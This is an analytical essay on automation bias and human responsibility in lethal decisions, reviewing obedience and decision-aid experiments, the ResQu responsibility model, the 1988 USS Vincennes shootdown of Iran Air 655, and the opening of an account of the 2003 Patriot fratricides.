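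Only one more man stopped when the teachers could hear the learner's protests. Most of the drop in obedience came when the learner was moved into the same room. Knowing that a person is suffering therefore seems to restrain people less than being with him does. But a learner in the room can also see the teacher, and some men may have stopped because they were ashamed to be watched. Milgram's four versions therefore don't show how an operator would behave when he can see the victim clearly on video but the victim can't see him.

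A later experiment comes closer to that situation. Ethical objections now rule out a direct repeat of Milgram's work, so Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. 23 of them saw and heard her, while 11 communicated with her only by text. Those who saw and heard her tended to act as if she were real and to show bodily signs of stress. This suggests that a picture on a screen can have some of the effect of a person's presence and that a text display may remove that effect, although the text group was very small. The experiment is more relevant to Cummings's concern with interfaces than to her concern with missile range.

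Milgram's four proximity versions were part of a larger series. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 conditions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 percent gave the maximum shock. They coded each condition on 14 properties and found that eight affected obedience, including how close the teacher was to the learner, how indirect his role was and how far he was from the experimenter. The analysis is limited because 21 conditions are few for separating the effects of 14 properties, however many people took part in each.

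Two conditions illustrate the other two properties. When a second person pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Obedience therefore rose with distance from the victim and fell with distance from the authority. A missile operator is usually far from the target and close to a superior, a combination that should produce the most obedience. Some of the apparent effect of distance from the target may come from having an officer nearby.

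None of these numbers measures felt responsibility. Milgram came closest when he asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the shocks between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Men who had gone to the end gave themselves a smaller share than men who had stopped. Cummings would predict this, but a man who believes he has just given someone 450 volts also has a strong motive to place most of the blame on others. The reduced sense of responsibility could therefore be a result of obeying rather than a cause of it.

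*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists several explanations of obedience that don't involve responsibility: people follow a social norm against openly defying authority, they are surprised to find themselves in an unexpected role, and they tend to continue what they have started. It also notes that only some of Milgram's conditions produced a clear obedient majority, a fact that popular accounts tend to leave out.

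In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested how distance affects people's willingness to kill ladybugs. Participants operated a fake machine that they believed killed the insects. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reported that people in the same room as the insects chose to kill fewer of them than people who worked the machine remotely. Whether remote participants believed the machine was in another room or another state made no significant difference. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that the effect is "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance".

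That fits poorly with Grossman's scale, on which resistance to killing falls steadily as range increases. Both Milgram's results and Rutchick's look more like a single drop once the victim is in another room. If so, a gunner ten miles from his target may already have most of the buffer that an operator a thousand miles away has. Armed forces could then do little about the problem by moving operators closer and would have to change the display instead. This conclusion is tentative, because participants can only imagine a machine in another state, the absence of a significant difference does not prove there is none, and an insect has no face that people can read.

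### Following a machine's advice

People who use an automated aid can make errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Volunteers watched a set of gauges while also doing a tracking task. Some had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they could check it against the gauges, which were always right. Volunteers without the aid monitored the gauges better than those with it.

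Cummings took her most striking figure on automation bias from this experiment. She reported that 39 of 40 participants committed errors of commission, and explained that they "almost always followed" incorrect automated directives. The figure supports the claim that nearly everyone is susceptible, but it doesn't show that participants almost always followed bad advice, because it would be the same if each of the 39 had followed it once and rejected it every other time. Supporting that second claim would require the proportion of wrong recommendations that participants followed.

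The task also gave people a good reason to rely on the aid. Someone doing two jobs at once will naturally leave one of them to a device that is usually right. Many military posts are much like this, but having two jobs makes the error look more like a poor choice about how to divide attention than blind faith in computers.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested whether people overtrust AI advice about life-and-death decisions in two experiments. Participants briefly saw images with symbols that marked people as enemies or civilians, identified each as one or the other, and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information, yet participants usually reversed their decisions when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen. Participants'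 confidence also rose when the robot agreed with them and fell when it disagreed.

The study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how people treat AI, because its robot was a prop and its participants were civilians. The test was also hard, because once the images had gone, participants could check the robot only against a fading memory. It is reasonable for someone who is unsure to defer to a second opinion if they have no reason to think the adviser is guessing. The result is a warning about systems that show an operator a target only briefly before he has to confirm it.

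In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. To make the groups similar, they kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with a limit of seven or ten seconds.

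After each first answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. Those in a control condition received no advice. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in training. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues started with two opposed hypotheses about automation bias. Cadets might show more of it than the public, because armies prize speed and most officers know little about how AI fails, or less, because West Point teaches them about military technology and they expect to depend on it in combat. The third hypothesis was that, whichever of these was right, cadets would show less algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

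The results best supported the second hypothesis. In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right, so the percentages understate the risk from a wrong recommendation. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Even the public's rate is far below what Holbrook and Skitka might lead one to expect.

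Cadets and the public hardly differed in algorithm aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 percent respectively, so the third hypothesis failed. I would not rely much on those percentages, because they look too high to measure aversion.

The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of these, or roughly 520, came with AI advice. The researchers' total of 516 therefore seems to cover nearly all the rounds with advice, although they describe the test as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. The advice was right about half the time, so the 229 cases of "aversion" would be almost nine in ten of the rounds with good advice. The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who agreed with the machine because they had already given the right answer and kept it.

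The same problem probably makes the cadets' advantage on automation bias look smaller than it was. Cadets scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, so wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer more often for cadets, yet they still changed their answers less.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did so because of their military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their regression gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they controlled for whether someone was a cadet. The groups also differed in ways that the matching did not adjust for. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became familiar to most students in that time. Fewer than half of the invited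 cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit.

One result bears directly on Cummings's claim that a computer can acquire authority. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training. They sensibly responded to the adviser's record, but a false or inflated record could mislead them. A good system also gives its users few reminders to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

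The cadets were identifying drawings for a survey, and Kahn and colleagues did not ask them who would be responsible for a mistake. The design also could not detect errors of omission. The experiment is good evidence that cadets do not necessarily defer to a machine when they can see the answer themselves. An officer who must approve a target from a summary he cannot check is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

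### Making people answer for their decisions

In the flight-simulator experiment that Cummings cited, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what participants expected to have to justify. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. According to Cummings, they also performed better overall.

She connected this with earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people who expect to explain their judgements think in a more complex and self-critical way and are less likely to give too much weight to what they learn first. Tetlock's participants were judging other people, and the flight experiment extended the idea to work with machines. Participants who expect to be asked why they did something need a better answer than "The computer told me to", so they have a reason to check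 the gauges.

Skitka and colleagues got participants to work more carefully without needing to know how responsible they felt. An armed force that wants its officers to check targets could therefore start by regularly asking them to explain their approvals, including those that turned out well.

The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. The participants who improved were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. A commander who asks an officer only how many targets he processed that day also holds him accountable, but gives him a reason to accept the machine's recommendations faster. Accountability was also easier to get right in the laboratory, because an experimenter has no stake in the result, whereas an officer's superior may share the blame for a bad strike and prefer not to ask about it.

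### Measuring the human share of a decision

An officer who says the computer decided may be making an excuse or describing the facts. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility, meaning how much the person actually contributes to what happens. Causal responsibility is distinct from felt responsibility and moral accountability but relevant to both.

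The method uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and one with odds of 90 to 10 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess it. Douer and Meyer take the uncertainty left in the outcome once one knows everything the automation did, and divide it by the total uncertainty in the outcome. For an operator who sees a machine's classification and makes the final choice, the formula is:

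Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's choice, Y is the machine's classification, H(X) is the entropy of the choice, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains when Y is known. The score ranges from 0, when the classification completely determines the choice, to 1, when the choice is independent of the classification.

Suppose a machine labels half of all objects "target" and half "not a target". An operator who always follows the machine scores 0, because her choice is certain once the label is known. Another operator overrides the machine at random 10 percent of the time. His choices are still split evenly, so their total uncertainty is one bit. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so he scores about 0.47.

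Now suppose that the machine is right 90 percent of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two labels. A third operator studies each object and reverses the machine exactly when it is wrong, so all her decisions are correct. The random overrider reverses nine correct labels for every wrong one, and his accuracy is 82 percent, which is lower than the machine's alone. Both operators override the machine 10 percent of the time, so the formula gives both a score of 0.47.

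Whether this is a flaw depends on the use of the score. It is defensible as a measure of causation, because the random overrider changes a tenth of the outcomes, and if he kills someone on a whim, he caused the death. But Douer and Meyer also offer the score as a measure of meaningful human involvement, and people who demand meaningful human control of weapons do not mean decisions made on a whim. Douer and Meyer start from the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, so a score above zero is necessary for meaningful control. The random overrider shows that it is not sufficient.

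The paper does not discuss random overriding. Its general model assumes no internal noise in the combined system, so all the uncertainty that the automation leaves unexplained counts as the human's contribution, including slips of the finger. In their weapon example, Douer and Meyer also assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and chooses whatever gives the best expected result. Such a person would never override at random, so the problem does not arise in the example, but it does when someone applies the formula to real operators. A better test of meaningful involvement would be whether the operator's overrides are related to the truth, as they are for the third operator but not for the second.

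A low score is also ambiguous. If the machine is always right, an officer who carefully checks every target will always agree with it and score 0, as will an officer who approves everything unread. Only the first officer would have caught an error. That difference matters most for moral accountability, but outcome statistics cannot capture it unless the machine makes mistakes.

In the weapon example, targets and harmless objects give off overlapping signals, and the operator and the machine each observe a different one. A sensible operator lowers her standard of evidence when the machine classifies an object as a target and raises it when it does not. How much she adjusts depends on how good the machine is. When its ability to tell targets from harmless objects is more than double hers, her score falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If they are equally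 good, she scores between about 40 and 60 percent when both are accurate, and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor.

Her share can rise again if her priorities differ from the designers'. If they cared mostly about missing no targets, and she cares much more about sparing civilians, she should trust the machine's labels less, even when it identifies targets more accurately than she does. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, a large difference of this kind raises the human share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

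The model gives the same score to an operator in the loop, who must approve a shot, and one on the loop, who can veto it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the distinction can matter less than people think, but they reach this result by leaving out time. Adams's forecast was about cases where the operator has too little time to decide. If the operator needs thirty seconds and has ten, a weapon that requires approval won't fire, but an operator on the loop would fail to stop it.

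Douer and Meyer use their results to warn against holding an operator liable for outcomes to which she contributed little. This is fair to someone who sits in a closed room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, but less fair to the victims of an officer who had an hour, a video feed and the authority to refuse, and whose share was small because he did not look. The score describes an average over many decisions, and Douer and Meyer say that it cannot determine responsibility for a single past event. A court would need to know what the officer could have done about the particular strike.

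### What people did and what they thought they had done

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the calculated share of responsibility with people's behaviour. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. They judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective, while a red or green light showed a classification system's output. They gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

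Douer and Meyer made the rectangles hard to distinguish for half the students and easier for the rest. The weaker of two classification systems identified 69 percent of items correctly, and the stronger one 87 percent. With perfect judgment and no help, students with the harder task could do about as well as the weaker system, and those with the easier task about as well as the stronger one. Every student completed 100 trials with each system. Douer and Meyer then calculated the share an ideal inspector would have contributed and the share the students actually contributed, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

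| Student's ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Student's own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were close in two cases and fairly close in a third. The exception was the weaker students with the stronger system, who should have relied on it for almost the whole decision but kept nearly half of the decision for themselves. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. Some of it may have been inconsistency, because a student whose attention wanders also departs from the light unpredictably, and the formula counts that as the student's responsibility.

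A second experiment found the same mismatch with 30 students, who all worked with the harder rectangles and a strong system. When the system's priorities matched the students', the predicted share was again 12 percent and the measured share 43 percent. The other system favored catching defects so heavily that it also flagged 65 percent of good items. The students relied on it much less, and their measured share rose to 85 percent, against a predicted 73 percent.

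Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, which overstates the model's accuracy. A correlation shows only whether the shares rise and fall together, so it can be nearly perfect even when the model predicts 12 percent and the measured share is 46 percent. This one was also calculated from six group averages, which hide how much individuals varied.

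These students trusted the machine too little, whereas Skitka's and Holbrook's participants trusted it too much. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. The students had one simple job, had up to 30 seconds to look at each rectangle, and were told after every trial whether they had been right. Skitka's volunteers were busy with a second task. Nobody in a targeting cell gets immediate, reliable feedback that the last decision was wrong, so the factory game is a poor guide to how far officers would defer to a machine.

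It is more useful as evidence about how people judge their own part. The students' ratings followed their measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94 across the same six averages. Yet Douer and Meyer found that the strongest influence on the ratings was how good the students thought the system was, which mattered more than what they had actually done. In the second experiment, the students' opinion of the system accounted for about three quarters of the indirect effect on their ratings. The students gave all these opinions in one questionnaire, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. Still, the pattern resembles Cummings's fear that people who think highly of a machine will conclude that they did little, somewhat independently of how much they did.

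The ratings do not quite measure felt responsibility, however. The students said how much they had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have managed without it. A person could report relying heavily on the system and still feel that a mistake was her fault. The students also rated whether a human who uses such a system "remains responsible for the classification process", which came closer to measuring felt responsibility. Weaker students with the stronger system rated their own contribution at only 2.5, but their rating on this question was 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale. With the weaker system, both groups of students gave ratings of about 5.9 on this question.

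Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale and concluded that people judge another person's responsibility much as they judge their own. Rescaling hides a gap in the raw scores. The students seem to have distinguished between contributing to a decision and being responsible for it, and they were more willing to give up contribution than responsibility, though both ratings fell when the system was better. The task was sorting rectangles, and the worst consequence was losing two points.

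Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on the system's performance, their own performance and their share of the decisions, so that they and their managers can judge the operators' responsibility more accurately. The first two would help an operator decide when to trust the machine. The third could do harm in a weapon system, because an operator who sees that his share is, for example, 12 percent has an official figure to support the thought that he is mostly not responsible for the killing.

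## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

Cummings and Singer cite the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case in which computers led people to kill by mistake. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at what its crew took for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The missiles hit an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. Cummings blamed the ship's displays, and Singer blamed the crew's trust in the computer. The Navy concluded that the computer had been right and a crew under stress had misread it. The ship's computers recorded the airliner's height, speed and position on magnetic tape, so these accounts can be tested.

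Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking each other's oil shipping, and the United States had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit an American warship, the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Commanders in the Gulf then received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attack before firing. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines, and American intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

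The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft and ships at once. Singer lists four modes, and people can override the system in all of them. In Semi-Automatic, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In Automatic Special, they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Automatic, the system works without its operators, though they still receive its data. In Casualty, it does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit. The Vincennes was using Semi-Automatic, which gives the computer the least autonomy.

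### Seven minutes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The table follows his timeline in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are converted to Iranian time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Airliner's distance and altitude | Aboard the Vincennes |
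|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The crew challenge an Iranian patrol plane to the west, which promises to keep away |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew send the airliner a first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military transponder code and a "possible F-14"; one of the ship's guns jams |
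| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The air-warfare officer hears reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

The missiles launched 17 seconds after the captain, William Rogers, turned the key, and hit the airliner 21 seconds later at 13,500 feet. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and was inside its air corridor, about three miles from the centre line.

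Rogers had known for about three minutes and 40 seconds that the aircraft might be a threat when he decided to fire. For most of that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. They had fired on the ship's helicopter at 9:45, and the Vincennes had been shelling two groups of boats since 10:13. After one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room. Rogers kept his display on the boats and relied on his air-warfare officer to tell him about the aircraft. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers had less than a minute to make the actual decision.

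The airliner never answered the warnings. Some messages on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14", but the Vincennes crew also warned an "unknown aircraft" on the civil distress frequency, and a British warship recorded those calls. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* attributes to the International Civil Aviation Organization a finding that the crew used the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent F-14, which is therefore only partly right. Fogarty accepted that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. He thought the pilot was probably not listening because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

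### The code and the track number

Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which a transponder answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout, with the code 6760, and Aegis recorded no other reply from it. But at 10:20 the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

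He was using a separate device that picked up replies only from a distance he had set. According to the Department of Defense, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The setting did not follow the aircraft, so the device kept collecting replies from the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. Another operator queried the airliner again and got only Mode III, which an F-14 could also use, and the first operator did not change his mind.

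The crew referred to aircraft by track number. The airliner's number was first 4474 and changed to 4131 while it was still more than 30 miles away. By 10:22 the number 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, and one operator selected that track for five seconds. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received an answer about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out confusion over 4474. Still, his published timeline does not show that Rogers or his adviser used the old number, or that the distant aircraft was descending.

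### What the display can explain

The four large screens in front of Rogers showed aircraft as symbols and could not display altitude. A small readout at each console gave a selected aircraft's altitude, but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Cummings quotes the science writer Eric Lerner, who pointed out that operators had to work this out "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator" during a battle. Someone who read 10,000 feet at 10:22 and 11,230 feet a minute later could tell that the aircraft was climbing only if he remembered the first number.

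This explains how an operator could miss a climb, but several crew members remembered altitudes of about 7,800 feet just before the launch, when the aircraft was actually above 12,000. Telling those numbers apart does not require a rate of change. Fogarty traced one such memory to the falling wreck, which passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The operator seems to have read the number correctly but later remembered seeing it before the launch.

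The reports of a descent that Rogers heard before firing came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the aircraft's progress whenever the voice circuit was free. Fogarty suggested that he may have swapped distance and altitude, or called out only distances, which others took for altitudes. Two details in the Department of Defense report make such a mix-up more likely than Fogarty acknowledged. The coordinator reportedly described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate listeners would infer if they heard the distances "twelve, eleven, ten" as thousands of feet. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but it was then at 12,950 feet.

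If that is what happened, better equipment might have prevented it. If the large screen had shown an altitude, Rogers could have checked what he was hearing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" on that screen, much as Lerner's criticism implies. The transponder device is even better evidence of bad design, because its setting should have followed the selected aircraft.

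Cummings nevertheless overstates her case. Citing the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, she wrote that the accident investigation had found that the displays caused the accident, but Fogarty recommended changes to the displays without calling them the cause. She also described the airliner as climbing away from the ship, when it was climbing towards the ship. Rogers therefore had some real reasons for alarm. An unidentified aircraft was closing on him from a partly military airfield during a battle, and it was not answering.

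### Whether the crew deferred to the computer

The evidence conflicts with most of Singer's account, which would make the shootdown a clear case of automation bias. Singer wrote that Aegis gave the airliner an icon that made it seem to be an F-14, and that none of the 18 people on the command crew would challenge the computer. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The identification supervisor announced that the plane was an F-14, and another crew member then typed that label onto the large screen. An operator also assigned the "assumed enemy" label. Regional instructions applied that label to every track from Iran, and Crist later ordered them corrected.

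One officer did object, jumping up at 10:21 to tell Rogers that the aircraft was possibly a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Singer also claimed that the Navy's confidence in Aegis let the ship fire without asking senior officers. But the air-warfare officer did ask the regional commander, who agreed to the ship firing on condition that it warn the aircraft first.

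According to a less heavily redacted copy of the Department of Defense report, no aircraft set off the ship's automatic alerts during the engagement, and only Rogers and his tactical action officer had the authority to release weapons. Firing took a series of deliberate human acts, whereas the Patriot operators of 2003 had seconds to veto a shot.

The air-warfare officer's testimony is the best evidence against Singer. The officer could have checked the altitude on the readout in front of him, but he deferred to his colleagues and passed on what he had heard. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

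Crowe pointed out that no sensor had ruled out an F-14. An automatic ship programmed to fire at unidentified aircraft that kept approaching could also have shot down the airliner, even without a false report that it was descending.

A weaker version of Singer's explanation remains possible. Once someone had typed "F-14" on a shared screen, the label looked like any other information from Aegis, and people who had not heard where it came from may have trusted it for that reason. Fogarty could not test this because the tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers had on their consoles.

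### Expectation and overload

The Navy's explanation relies on a psychiatrist and a physiologist who joined the inquiry after its hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they already believe. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14, so he may have perceived it descending as an attacking aircraft would.

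Recent experience encouraged that belief. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. Yet more than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through the area. The crew seems to have based its expectations about approaching aircraft on the unusual cases that ships had challenged.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. It had no Aegis system, but two of its operators thought the aircraft was an airliner, and its captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships and this one was emitting no radar signals. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Its calmer crew drew the right conclusion from similar information. This supports the Navy's emphasis on stress but does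 not prove that stress distorted anyone's perception. Confusing distance with altitude would be enough to explain the reports of a descent aboard the Vincennes, and the crew's expectations would then explain why nobody questioned them.

Adams's argument that data overload would keep people from intervening fits this case better than the idea that the crew shifted responsibility onto a machine. The correct altitude was available at the consoles, but the people who needed it had no attention to spare. The air-warfare officer was defending the ship and the wider force against aircraft while acting as the main radio link to headquarters. So many stations had joined the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get a message across.

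Some of this overload was avoidable. Rogers had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf, and a less experienced officer filled a post that would normally have provided a second check. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* describes a 1992 thesis that attributes the shootdown to such organisational factors instead of stress. Rogers also had some choice about how much else he would be handling when the airliner arrived, because the ship had gone towards the gunboats. The less redacted Department of Defense copy records that the ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, a finding missing from the public version. In their radio warnings, the crew had said it was in international waters.

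### Who answered for it

The first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said that the aircraft had been diving at over 500 miles an hour, outside its usual corridor. The ship had reported it descending at 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour), so Crowe was probably passing on what the crew had told their superiors. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), John Buche, a State Department official, recalled that the government was in "full damage-control mode".

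Fogarty reported on 28 July that nobody in the Navy had been negligent or culpable, and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. A week later Crist rejected that recommendation and issued the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, though he supported Rogers's decision. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the report had been decisive and advised withdrawing the letter. He argued that the officer was not culpable and that such letters are meant to be private, which was impossible after so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter on 19 August.

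Crowe's second reason is strange, because it means that the more public a disaster is, the harder it is to censure anyone mildly for it. His disagreement with Crist about the effect of the report also matters less than it seems. The officer's failure to glance at a number in front of him before advising his captain to fire was a lapse whether or not a correct report would have changed the outcome. The pressure he was under is a reason to blame him less, but the question is still fair to ask.

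All three reviewers belonged to the chain of command responsible for the operation. Fogarty was on Crist's staff, and Crowe wrote that the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf had not been a focus of the inquiry. Fogarty found that ships there lacked adequate information on airline schedules and routes, but he did not say who should have supplied it. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his command of the ship and gave the air-warfare officer a commendation medal.

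Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on liability. Fandom's *Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The Black Vault notes that it paid *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal liability. Both sources give an average of about $213,000 per passenger, but they divide the total by all 290 dead, including the crew and foreigners, so the average per Iranian victim was higher. No court ever required an American officer or official to justify the shootdown.

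### Whether the machine served as an excuse

Rogers gave the inquiry many reasons for firing, including the missing replies, the reported descent and the recent arrival of F-14s. He did not cite a decision by the computer, and nobody quoted in the investigation claimed that Aegis had chosen the target. Fogarty did not ask whether the crew felt responsible, so the case provides little evidence about that part of Cummings's theory. But one operator did not sound detached when he told Fogarty that he had been unable to get the altitude he remembered out of his mind.

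The Navy had more reason to defend Aegis than to blame it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that senior officers had feared for weeks that the tragedy would discredit the system, and that the leaked findings blamed its operators instead. Fogarty then excused the operators because of stress and lack of time, and Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner take off into a battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

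The judgement that Aegis had "functioned as designed" most benefited those who had built, bought and deployed it. Fogarty himself wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had been designed mainly for the open ocean. They could work as intended and still be unsuitable for a narrow sea crossed by 18 commercial air routes, and no one had to answer for the decision to use them there.

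## The Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft, 2003

The captain of the Vincennes had to turn a key before his ship could fire, but the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a mode in which it fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings, who mistakenly dated the war to 2004, cited an Army report for her claim that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She added that the operators admitted they lacked the training to manage such a complex system by exception. Singer also thought the crews had only a veto and were unwilling to use it. This account partly fits the loss of the F/A-18 but fits the loss of the Tornado less well.

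### How a battery chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. A command centre at battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, software compares its flight path with stored criteria and sends a transponder query like those the Vincennes sent. The software then displays a symbol marking the object as an aircraft or a type of missile.

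Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explained that in semi-automatic mode a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and thought automatic mode unsuitable for use against aircraft. Patriot's engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

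When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews turned it on to shoot at Iraqi Scud missiles, because such engagements are too fast and complex for people to direct step by step. Hawley thought the war left the Army overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning that it was heading for trouble, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

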